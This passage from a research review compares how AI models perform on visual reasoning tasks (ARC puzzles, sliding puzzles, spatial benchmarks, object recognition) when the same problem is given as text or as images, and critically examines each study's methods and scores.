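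Claude's results support only the claim about images. With text, it solved 52 puzzles without stating the intended rule and stated the intended rule for 64 puzzles that it got wrong. Because these numbers are similar, its accuracy was close to the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule.

The rules also help explain why the models did worse with pictures. The modality gap for o3 was 46 points in correct grids but only 17 in intended rules, and for Gemini it was 55 and 23. Both models often found the intended rule from the picture but failed to produce the correct grid. Claude's gap was 48 points in correct grids and 43 in intended rules, so it mostly failed to find the rule.

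People relied on unintended rules less often than the models did. When o3 produced a correct grid from text input, 27% of the rules it gave were unintended or incorrect. Beger and colleagues report about 7% for people, but nearly a fifth of the human rules could not be classified. Excluding those raises the human figure to 9%, which is still a third of o3's.

### Answers in numbers and pictures of several grids

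Models had to answer in numbers even when they were given pictures, which weakens the comparison between formats. A model given a matrix can copy most of the answer from its input, while a model given a picture has to count the rows and columns and translate every colour into its code. People produced the grid with an editing tool, so they didn't have to translate anything.

Beger and colleagues found signs of visual errors in 49% of o3's image answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. These errors included wrong grid sizes, slightly misplaced objects and wrong colour codes. These figures combine mistakes in reading the picture with mistakes in writing the answer, so they don't show how much each contributed.

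When Beger and colleagues scored answers more leniently, accepting grids with extra brackets or other separators, every image score stayed the same. Claude's text score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, so strict scoring had made the gap between its text and image scores look smaller than it was. The lenient scoring still rejected answers that described the grid in words, which some models gave only for images.

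Having models draw their answers would avoid the translation into numbers but cause other problems. *MMGR* (2025), which tests image and video generators on ARC puzzles, has to score separately whether the drawn grid stays intact and whether its colours are right.

The layout of the pictures may also have lowered the image scores. When Mitchell and colleagues tried different layouts with GPT-4V, it solved puzzles only if every grid was a separate image. Beger and colleagues put all the examples in one picture, and they acknowledge that other prompts might get better results.

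All these problems weaken the case that the models see poorly, but they make it more likely that image accuracy understates the models' competence. If a model fails because it has to answer in numbers or read a crowded picture, its low score is even weaker evidence of how well it can find rules.

### Judging the rules

Classifying the rules took human judgement. When four people independently classified 192 of them, each pair agreed on 85% on average. Beger and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and the measure corrects for agreement by chance. This agreement is reasonably good, but the differences between accuracy and the share of intended rules are only 8 to 18 points. Those differences would be unreliable if the judges consistently favoured one category in unclear cases.

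The rule a model states may also differ from how it got its answer. In more than 90% of the answers checked, the rule matched the grid the model gave. That makes the rules informative, but a model could still have found the grid another way and come up with the rule afterwards.

The unintended class is also broad. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini treated a cell as outside if it touched black cells that connected to the edge of the grid. This is close to a proper definition of "outside" and would work on many other grids. Claude's rule of picking the second-smallest of the rarest numbers depends on arbitrary colour codes, so it would often fail on a new grid. Both rules count as unintended because neither uses the concept as a person would, but Claude's is much stronger evidence of a lack of competence.

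People might also use more unintended rules if they had to work from number matrices, though nobody has tested this on ConceptARC. But the format does not seem to be the main reason the models used such rules. Among the rules that fitted the examples, about 30% were unintended with text and 27% with images.

### More test grids and different symbols

Other experiments test whether a model has understood a rule without judging how it words the rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote programs that generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. A model should solve all ten if it has found a general rule, but fail on some if its rule fits the examples only by coincidence.

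Qwen3.5-27B, the best of eight open models tested with number matrices, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one of a puzzle's ten test grids for 93% of puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. A standard score based on one or a few test grids would therefore overstate how reliably the model solves the puzzles. But mistakes in applying the right rule may account for part of the drop. A model that uses the right rule but makes a mistake on 5% of grids would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

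*PotARCin* (2026) extends this approach by testing each rule in five ways, because producing a correct grid is only one use of a rule.

Beger and colleagues also checked whether models depend on the digits themselves by replacing each digit with a symbol, such as `!` for 0 and `?` for 1. They gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2 at medium effort, running each version twice on ARC-AGI-1 (the current name of the original ARC) and on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

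| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Replacing the digits with symbols preserved the information about the colours but lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by about 14 points. Beger and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 had adapted too closely to the digits by training on ARC puzzles. The symbols may also have been harder to process for reasons unrelated to ARC, for example if the tokeniser split them less regularly. In either case, a score on digit matrices partly measures familiarity with digits. The drop in accuracy was also as large as many of those in earlier sections when text was replaced with images.

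### Describing the pictures before solving the puzzle

If models fail mainly because they misread pictures, having them describe each picture first should help. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in two stages in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. First, a model described each image without seeing the others, so that it could not compare them and find the rule early. Then a model received the images and their descriptions and tried to solve the puzzle.

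The experiments used three tests. Mini-ARC has puzzles like ARC's on 5-by-5 grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of drawings and decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up.

| Test | Model that solved the puzzle | Model that wrote the descriptions | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
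| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | 22.0% | 82.5% |

GPT-4o scored 93.0% on ACRE by itself. LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, came fairly close when given GPT-4o's descriptions, so most of the difference between the two models on this test seems to come from what they extracted from the images.

The descriptions may have helped with reasoning as well as perception, although Wang and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to better perception. Their prompts told the model to look for objects, colours and shapes, as people do, and deciding which objects a grid contains is often part of finding the rule. Writing the descriptions also let the models do more work before answering. A run with exact number matrices in place of the descriptions would have shown how well GPT-4o could reason about Mini-ARC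 without errors in reading the pictures.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. The table shows the number of errors when each model wrote its own descriptions.

| Test | Puzzles checked | Images only: perception | Images only: reasoning | With descriptions: perception | With descriptions: reasoning |
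|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 50 | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 100 | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE | 50 | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |

Without descriptions, 103 of 120 errors were perception errors. However, each failure was assigned to its earliest error, so the count leaves out any reasoning errors that would have followed. On Mini-ARC, descriptions removed 15 perception errors but added 8 reasoning errors, so the total fell by only 7. GPT-4o evidently could not have solved many of the puzzles it misread even if it had read them correctly. Eliminating perception errors would therefore have prevented far fewer than 103 failures.

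### Finding the rule in pictures and applying it to numbers

Besides using descriptions, another way to combine the two formats is to use each for the step it suits best. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang and colleagues split solving ARC puzzles into two steps, finding the rule and applying it, and varied the format of each separately. The table shows accuracy on 400 puzzles.

| Model | Rule found and applied in text | Rule found in images, applied in text | Rule found and applied in images |
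|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

The last two columns use the same rule, so the difference between them comes from applying it. With images, o4-mini lost 20.5 points at this step, which fits the finding that o3 and Gemini often stated the right rule for a picture and then gave a wrong grid.

The advantage of images for finding the rule is much less certain. For o4-mini, the 3-point gain amounts to 12 of the 400 puzzles. Under McNemar's test, that gain is significant only if switching formats changed the result on at most 37 puzzles. But all three models improved by about the same amount, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

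This advantage also seems to conflict with the results on ConceptARC, where every model found fewer intended rules from images than from text. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the examples again as text when the models applied the rule, which may explain the difference because the models could then correct a vague or partly misread rule. Only models that had found the rule from images saw the puzzle in both formats, so the gain may come from using two formats and not from images being better for finding rules.

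Zhang and colleagues then added a visual check. They drew the model's answer as a picture, and the model judged whether it fitted the examples and tried again if it did not. With both methods, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.8% for o4-mini, from 35.0% to 42.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 20.3% to 22.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B. The visual check alone raised o4-mini's accuracy by 2.5 points after three rounds, compared with 1 point for checking in text.

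Models can also be trained to split the work between images and text. After training on about 200,000 generated puzzles, a text model with 8 billion parameters solved 9.8% of ARC puzzles. A pair of models of that size, one trained to find rules in images and the other to apply them in text, solved 13.3%. The pair had twice as many parameters, which may account for some of the difference.

Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, combined formats on a larger scale. His system produces up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle by reasoning about text, reasoning about images and writing code. Three judge models then read all the candidates' reasoning and choose two answers to submit. Land reasons that most attempts at a hard puzzle often miss the correct answer, so it helps to use formats that lead to different mistakes.

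The system scored 72.9% on non-public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model at the time. This comparison can't show how much the images contributed, because the system also had code, many more attempts and the judges.

### Solvers built as vision models

Some researchers replace the language model altogether. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. Its solver, VARC, places the grid on a larger canvas, cuts the canvas into patches, and predicts the colour of every pixel in the answer. It trains on the same grids at different sizes and positions so that it learns to recognise a pattern wherever it appears.

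VARC also trains on the examples of each test puzzle before answering it. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) reports that VARC's earlier training included hundreds of thousands of generated examples, which greatly improved its results. Its success therefore can't be credited to the visual approach alone.

Mondorf and colleagues trained a version of VARC from scratch on the three examples of each of their 1,600 puzzles. It has only 18 million parameters but solved 17.6% of the test grids. Qwen3-32B, a language model that worked from number matrices, solved 10.5%, and Qwen3.5-27B solved 63.5%. When VARC got 24 examples per puzzle, it solved 77.4% of the grids and got all ten grids right on 58.3% of puzzles. The language models had only three examples per puzzle, so this result mainly shows how much additional examples help.

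VARC is given the exact colour of every cell, whereas a VLM has to read the colours from a picture. This means VARC can't misjudge the size of the grid or confuse two shades. Its results suggest that a model benefits from processing a grid in two dimensions, but we can infer little from them about how well a VLM would do if it read pictures more accurately.

Vision models and language models may also solve different puzzles. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025) compared a video-generating model with a language model on ARC, and each solved some puzzles that the other did not.

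### Scores in late 2026

With number matrices, the best systems now score higher than the average person. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports average individual accuracy of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. By February 2026, Land's system, which used images as well as matrices, had reached 94.5% and 72.9%.

Scores on familiar puzzles may overstate the models' ability. The eight open language models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. But the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, they often show a count as stripes drawn over the grid instead of as a separate bar.

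The way numbers are presented also matters. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, uses interactive games whose screens are grids of integers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compared nine ways of presenting the opening screens of two games to a model. The project's original text format listed coordinates without explaining how the objects were related. It used 3,500 tokens per screen, and the model scored only 3 of 28 points for understanding the scene. The model mistook the gauge showing the remaining moves for decoration. Two screens are too few to rank the formats, but they show that a model can struggle to use even a complete list of positions.

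Progress on number matrices does not show that models have improved as much with pictures. Nearly all published ARC scores, including those from the official competitions, are for puzzles given as number matrices. Beger and colleagues tested models on images, but only models from 2025.

Scores with images have probably risen since then, because misreading caused many of the failures and newer models read grids much better. But in *Grid2Matrix*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did very well on 12-by-12 grids and often failed on 20-by-20 grids. ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30, so on the largest puzzles these two models would probably still do much worse with pictures than with numbers.

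## Spatial puzzles and navigation in text, flat view and perspective view

ARC puzzles use flat grids and take a single answer. A sliding puzzle takes a series of moves, and its board can be shown in a flat view from above, in perspective or as text. *iVISPAR* (Mayer, Ballout and colleagues, 2025) compared all three formats on the same boards. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 90% of the boards in the flat view, 45% as text and 29% in perspective. It did better with flat images than with text, whereas reasoning models did far better on ARC-style puzzles with number matrices than with pictures.

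### The rules of the sliding puzzle

The board is a four-by-four grid. Each object has a different combination of shape (sphere, pyramid, cube or cylinder) and colour (red, green, blue or yellow). The model sees the current board and a goal board, and types commands such as "move blue sphere right". A command moves one object by one square, but only if the destination is on the board and empty. After each command, the model sees the updated board. The game ends when the board matches the goal or after 20 commands.

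In the text format, the prompt describes both boards as a string of characters. The flat view shows them from above, and the perspective view shows them at an angle. Both views have chess-style coordinates along the edge of the board and on empty squares. In every format, the models also received their last two moves and the corresponding boards, and reasoned in writing before each command.

Mayer and colleagues generated 300 boards, three for each combination of 2 to 11 objects and a shortest solution of 2 to 11 moves. Each model played all 300 in each format. The researchers found the shortest solutions with A\*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the position with the lowest total of moves made and estimated moves remaining. They chose only boards on which no object forces another into a detour, so the length of the shortest solution is the sum of the objects' separate distances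 to their goals.

### One board by hand

Here is a small example with a red cube (R), a blue sphere (B) and a green pyramid (G):

```
Current board        Goal board
4  .  .  .  .        4  .  .  .  .
3  .  R  .  .        3  .  .  G  .
2  .  B  G  .        2  .  R  .  .
1  .  .  .  .        1  B  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d           a  b  c  d
```

Getting the red cube from b3 to b2 takes one move, getting the blue sphere from b2 to a1 takes two, and getting the green pyramid from c2 to c3 takes one. The shortest solution therefore has four moves, for example blue left, blue down, red down, green up.

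The order of moves matters even on this easy board. If the model starts with "move red cube down", nothing happens, because the blue sphere is still on b2.

Success shows only whether a model finished. Mayer and colleagues also measured step deviation, which is meant to show how far a model strays from the shortest solution, even in games it never finishes. After each command, A\* calculates the fewest moves still needed to solve the board. Suppose the model wastes its first command on the blocked red cube. It still has four moves left, while a perfect player would have three, so the model is one move behind. If it next moves the green pyramid down instead of up, it has five moves left, while a perfect player would have two, so it is three behind.

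This reading of the measure is an inference, because the formula can't be right as printed. It subtracts the moves needed at the start from the moves still needed, so a perfect solution of the example would score 0 − 4 = −4, but the paper describes zero as perfect. Comparing with a perfect player gives a perfect solution a score of zero and produces values of about the published size.

### Scores in the three formats

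The table shows the share of boards that each model completed.

| Model | Text | Flat view | Perspective view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.3% | 89.7% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.3% | 47.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 37.3% | 9.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 19.3% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 22.7% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 15.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

In the version published in November 2025, Mayer and colleagues still conclude that VLMs do better in the flat view than with text or in perspective. In these figures, that is true of the three proprietary models, but the three open models did best with text. The average over all six models is 31% in the flat view and 22% with text, but much of that gap comes from Claude, without which the averages are 19% and 17%.

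Every model except GPT-4o did worst with the perspective view. The boards, labels and commands were the same as in the flat view, so the loss must come from the change in how the board looks. Claude lost 61 points. Nothing on these boards is stacked, so the models did not have to account for hidden parts, unlike when they count the blocks in a solid object.

Step deviation shows a similar pattern. Claude averaged 1.4 in the flat view, 3.6 with text and 4.1 in perspective. If the measure compares a model with a perfect player, a model that never moved anything would average about 5.4 over 20 commands. Four of the six models did worse than that in perspective, which would mean that their moves took them further from the goal on average.

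Thirty people played the same boards by typing the same commands, and they did better than the models. They played only in the perspective view, so their results can't show whether that view is harder for people too, or how Claude's 90% in the flat view compares with human play. People could also remember the whole game, while the models saw only the last two steps.

All six models date from 2024, so these scores are best treated as historical. By 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash could transcribe every one of Liu's black-and-white grids of up to 12 by 12 cells, so a labelled 4-by-4 board seen from above should no longer be hard to read. It is less clear whether perspective views still lower newer models' scores as much.

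### Wasted moves

Mayer and colleagues sorted the commands into five kinds. Effective moves bring the board closer to the goal, and ineffective moves take it further away. The other three kinds leave the board unchanged: moves onto an occupied square, moves off the board, and commands in the wrong form.

Few commands had the wrong form, so the models understood how to play. In the perspective view, they often moved objects away from the goal. In some formats, some models also often tried to move onto occupied squares or off the board. Mayer and colleagues suggest that these models could not identify which squares were blocked or exactly where an object stood.

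The models did worse on pictures as the number of objects grew. With text, the number of objects made little difference, but the models had trouble when the solution was long.

Success rates exaggerate differences in how well a model chooses its moves, because a moderate loss of accuracy per move can turn a very good score into a poor one. Suppose each move takes the board either one step closer to the goal or one step further away, and the chance of a correct move stays the same throughout. A model that moves correctly 80% of the time would then complete about 92% of these boards within 20 commands. At 60% accuracy it would complete about 45%, and at 50% about 23%. Claude's three scores cover nearly the same range. Real games are less regular, since models also waste moves and tend to fail on the same boards.

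### Why text was not the best format

Mayer and colleagues think that models did well in the flat view because their training included spatial tasks with flat pictures. They did not test this explanation, and it would account for the results only if the proprietary models had much more of this training than the open ones.

Another possible explanation is that the printed coordinates make the flat view partly a text format. They may help in the same way as the digits inside the squares in Levental's experiment. In iVISPAR, a printed "a2" shows the model that the square is empty and what it is called.

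The text version may have made the same fact harder to find. Models were prompted to write out an "object coordinate list", so the text boards were probably also lists. The example above would be "red cube b3, blue sphere b2, green pyramid c2". Such a list names only the occupied squares, so a model has to check every object to learn whether a2 is empty. If so, the text version would get harder as the number of objects grows, but Mayer and colleagues found little sign of that.

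A confusion about directions would fit the results better. A model can see which way is up in a picture, but with a list of coordinates it has to know whether moving up from a3 leads to a4 or a2. If it guesses wrong, it moves objects away from the goal, and it may repeat the mistake once the evidence drops out of its short memory. Longer solutions give it more chances to make this mistake, however many objects are on the board. This explanation is also untested, but one could test it by explaining the directions in the prompt or by typing the board as rows of characters, as in the example above.

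Mayer and colleagues kept the labels in every picture, so we can't tell from their scores how much the labels helped. Labels alone were clearly not enough, because the perspective view had them too.

### Maps, mazes and grids of animals

Wang, Ming and colleagues, in *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?*, a paper from 2024, found the opposite of Claude's result. Their benchmark, SpatialEval, presents each problem as text, as a picture, and as both together. Each of its three artificial tasks writes positions in a different way:

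- Maps show named places at scattered points. The text gives directions between pairs of places, such as which one is south-east of the other.
- Mazes consist of coloured blocks in the picture and of characters in the text, with `#` for a wall, a space for an open cell and `X` for the route. The questions ask, for example, how many right turns the route takes.
- Grids have five rows and five columns, with an animal in each cell. The text writes each row as names separated by vertical bars.

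The map text is enough to answer the questions, but it leaves out distances and many of the relations between places. One question is how many places lie south-west of Himalayan Hot Springs. The text lists two, Dragonfly Drones and Gale Gifts. A reader has to infer the third, Unicorn Umbrellas. Gale Gifts is north-east of Unicorn Umbrellas, so Unicorn Umbrellas must be south-west of Gale Gifts and therefore of the hot springs. In the picture, all three places are below and to the left of the hot springs.

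On maps and mazes, few of the open models did much better than guessing in either format. On the grids of animals, scores were clearly higher with text than with pictures. Mistral-7B, a language model, scored 62.1% with text, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a VLM built on it, scored 47.1% with pictures. Proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also did worse with the picture alone than with text.

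Wang and colleagues then gave VLMs the text with the right picture, no picture, random visual noise, or the picture from a different problem. The table shows the results for the grids of animals.

| Model | Right picture | No picture | Noise | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 73.1% | 61.5% | 41.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 47.8% | 58.1% | 51.1% | 36.3% |
| Bunny-Phi-2-EVA | 40.1% | 48.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
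| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 39.0% | 59.1% | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 34.9% | 42.5% | 36.5% | 33.9% |

All five models did better without the picture, although it agreed with the text. As in CrossMath, a redundant picture lowered accuracy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that VLMs rely little on pictures when the text is sufficient, noting that a wrong picture often did no harm on the mazes. But most models were close to guessing there, so they had little accuracy to lose. On the grids, the wrong picture lowered accuracy by 17 points for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and by 10 or more for two other models, so these three did use the picture.

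Adding text to the picture raised GPT-4V's score on the grids by 25.6 points, and GPT-4o scored 98.9% with both. Wang and colleagues suggest that a VLM's automatic translation of a picture for its language model is worse than a person's written description. The model also doesn't have to recognize any objects in the text version of the grids, which has the word "rabbit" where the picture has a drawing of one.

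### First-person views and maps

In iVISPAR, the model sees the whole board from outside. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) puts the model inside the space instead. Its benchmark, SPACE, adapts classic psychological tests for AI models. In the navigation tasks, the model follows a walk through one of ten artificial environments. It then has to estimate directions and distances between landmarks, pick the correct map, retrace the route, or find a shortcut that the walk did not use.

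The environments come in three formats:

- First-person images show what a camera facing forward would see from the model's position.
- Map images show an area of 2.5 by 2.5 metres around the model from above, in flat colours like those of a Pac-Man game.
- Map text shows the same area as an array of characters.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose characters that the tokenisers of all the tested models turn into separate tokens. This keeps the columns regular. If each row has ten cells and a one-token line break, the cell directly below any other is always eleven tokens later. The mazes in SpatialEval lack this safeguard, and tokenisers often merge runs of `#` signs or spaces.

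When the task is to retrace a route or find a shortcut, a model that reaches the goal scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of its own path. If it takes 20 steps where 10 would have been enough, it scores 0.5, and if it never reaches the goal, it scores 0.

Multimodal models scored close to chance on key navigation tasks, even with the map images. The first-person view can't be the only problem, because the maps don't require the model to work out distances from perspective. The two kinds of image also contain different information, since the first-person view shows what is far ahead but nothing behind the camera, while the map shows every direction but only to just over a metre away. iVISPAR isolates the effect of perspective better, because both of its views show the whole board.

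SPACE also includes smaller tasks with shapes and objects, nearly all in both text and pictures. The strongest models did much better on some tests of attention and visual memory, especially when the tests were presented as arrays of characters. They performed near chance on other tasks, including mental rotation, which requires recognising a shape after it has been turned.

The picture version of the mental rotation test shows solid figures turned in three dimensions, whereas the text version shows flat arrays of characters. If a model does better with the text, this may be because a flat pattern is easier to rotate than a solid figure. One test, predicting the water level in a tilted container, exists only in pictures.

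### Drawing a path through a puzzle

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, April 2026), the most recent of these comparisons, also found a large loss with pictures. It tested models in Spatial-Gym, an environment with 500 test puzzles modelled on the video game *The Witness*. The model draws a line along the edges of a grid from a start to an exit, following rules set by symbols in the grid. For example, the line has to pass through every dot, separate squares of different colours, and touch a given number of edges around each triangle. At each step, the model sees its path so far and picks a legal direction.

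| Solver | Input | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | Picture | 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, the best model | Text | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Text | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text | 10.2% |
| A\*, ignoring the rules | None | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Picture | 2.8% |
| Random moves | None | 2.4% |

With pictures, Qwen3-VL-32B solved 14 puzzles instead of 51, hardly more than random moves would. People solved 98% of the puzzles from the same drawings, so the drawings contain the information needed to solve them. With text, the model did about as well as Qwen3-32B, a related model without image input. The ability to process images had therefore not weakened its reasoning about text.

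Kaesberg and colleagues found that the model had particular trouble matching positions in the picture to coordinates. The coordinates are awkward because they count both the grid lines and the cells between them, so a puzzle with two rows and two columns of cells has three lines in each direction but coordinates from 0 to 4. In the text version, the model can count entries in a row to find a position. The prompt for the picture version describes the picture in detail but mentions no printed coordinates, so the model has to work out the numbering from the drawing.

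The prompts may also have caused part of the loss. In the published instructions for pictures, 0 means up, 1 right, 2 down and 3 left, but in the message that the environment sends at each step, 0 means right, 1 up, 2 left and 3 down. If both were in use, a model that answered with a number from the instructions would have moved in the wrong direction. It could avoid this by writing the direction as a word or by following the list of legal moves in the message. Such a mix-up could produce a score this close to that of random moves, so the result needs repeating with consistent numbers.

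The paper is also unclear about what the model received. The main text describes the pictures as an addition to the text, but according to the appendix, they replace the written grid. If the appendix is right, Spatial-Gym compares a picture with text, but if the main text is right, adding the picture worsened the performance of a model that already had all the information it needed, as in SpatialEval.

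### Why the gap changes direction

No single feature of the materials can explain why models do better with text in some of these studies and with pictures in others. On the same iVISPAR boards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 44 points better in the flat view than with text, while LLaVA-OneVision-72B did 21 points worse. So part of the difference must come from the models, probably from how well they read pictures. The open models could barely use the flat view, and the models whose scores dropped most with pictures in SpatialEval were also early open ones.

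The test materials also matter. GPT-4o did worse with pictures than with text in SpatialEval, but in iVISPAR it solved six times as many boards in the flat view as with text. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, though an update is unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

One likely cause is how the text expresses position. Rows of animal names preserve the grid's layout, so a model can find a cell by counting. A list of coordinates gives exact positions, but the model must work out neighbours and directions, and with a list of relations it must connect one relation to the next. In SpatialEval, text worked well only for the rows of names. This result doesn't isolate the effect of notation, because looking up an animal is also easier than counting the turns in a maze, but it is consistent with the idea that iVISPAR's text was hard to use for planning moves.

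Coordinate labels probably help pictures in a similar way. With a labelled board, a model doesn't have to count squares or make up its own names for positions, as it apparently must with the drawings in Spatial-Gym. The size of the effect is unknown, but it could be measured by showing the same model the same board with and without labels.

More steps can widen a gap between formats but can't easily reverse it. As the calculation for iVISPAR shows, a format that leads to slightly better moves ends up far ahead in a long game. The way a model has to answer can also change its score, independently of the input format. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked for the whole path at once instead of one step at a time, GPT-OSS 120B rose from 16.0% to 21.6%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. That 5.4-point drop is nearly as large as the 7.4 points that Qwen3-VL-32B lost with pictures.

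The studies differ in how much the model has to remember. SpatialEval asks about a single scene, and Spatial-Gym draws the path so far into each new state, so neither requires much memory. In SPACE, the model has to combine a whole walk into one layout, which may be why even a simple map did not help much. In iVISPAR, the models had the same two steps of history in every format, but in the picture formats this meant extra images to compare. Mayer and colleagues kept the history short because long series of images often confused the models. The extra images put pictures at a disadvantage, so they can't explain why the proprietary models did best with flat-view pictures.

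## The same object in other poses, materials and drawing styles

Turning a solid object changes which parts of it a picture shows. If a mug's handle points away from the camera, the picture may look exactly like one of a mug without a handle. Covering the mug in wood grain or reducing it to a silhouette removes other clues. Two pictures of the same object therefore rarely contain the same information. They do share the object's shape, and researchers test whether a system can recognise that shape in both.

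A wrong answer can mean that the picture lacked the necessary information or that the system failed to use it. If people, or a network trained only on this task, can recognise the object in the same picture, the picture contains enough information.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested image classifiers, which assign each picture to one category from a fixed list. The main classifier, Inception-v3, had learned 1,000 categories from ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs. The researchers drew 3D computer models of 30 objects from road traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. When they showed each object from 36 common views, Inception-v3 named the object correctly in 83.2% of the pictures. When they rotated and positioned the objects at random, it named the median object correctly only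 3.1% of the time.

Small changes often caused errors. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 recognised and changed one setting at random. Tipping the object forwards or backwards led to a wrong answer in 83% of cases, and the smallest tilt that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees. Shifting the object sideways led to a wrong answer in 42% of cases.

The 3.1% reflects the object's position as well as its rotation. The object's distance from the camera varied at random, and correct answers were concentrated where it was close. Only the object's centre had to lie within the picture, so parts of it could fall outside. Alcorn and colleagues say that people can recognise many of the misclassified pictures, but they also call naming an object in any arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

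Their training experiment suggests that most of the pictures did contain enough information to identify the object. AlexNet, an older classifier, got 99.7% of random poses wrong. After training on random poses of the 30 objects, it got 6.7% of new poses of those objects wrong. But it still failed on 89.2% of poses of seven other objects from the same categories. It had learned what the 30 objects look like from all sides, but this did little to help it recognize a different bus or taxi.

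*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) tested people and newer systems. People recognised the objects very well, while image classifiers and most VLMs, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4, often failed. Gemini 1.5 was the exception and performed well. People needed time to recognise the objects, and when they saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the classifiers, although they made different mistakes.

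Training on several views of the same scene can also make a large difference. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested more than 300 people and several vision models on finding the object that did not match the others. People scored 78.9% on a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score 100%. DINOv2-Large, which was trained on single images, scored 28.5%. VGGT, which uses DINOv2-Large as its encoder but was trained on multiple views, scored 83.0%.

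### One object's shape with another's texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, changed the surface instead of the pose. They made 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image classifier, sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The researchers told the people that there was no right or wrong answer.

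The result is a score called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks classified images by texture more often than by shape.

Shape bias counts only the answers that match a picture's shape or its texture. If a network names the shape in 30 of 100 pictures, the texture in 10, and something else in 60, its shape bias is 75% (30 of 40). The score also measures preference rather than ability. A network that answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin might still be able to pick out the cat's outline if the task required it.

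Geirhos and colleagues also found that the networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on outline drawings. The networks had learned only from photographs, so the unfamiliar style may have hurt them as much as the missing texture.

Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings to test whether the networks' design or their training was responsible. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five guesses.

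| Training of ResNet-50 | Photographs | Repainted pictures | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% | 22% |
| Repainted pictures | 82.6% | 79.0% | 81% |

The same design can evidently learn to rely on shape when texture is no longer useful. What it learned from paintings also carried over to photographs much better than what it learned from photographs carried over to paintings.

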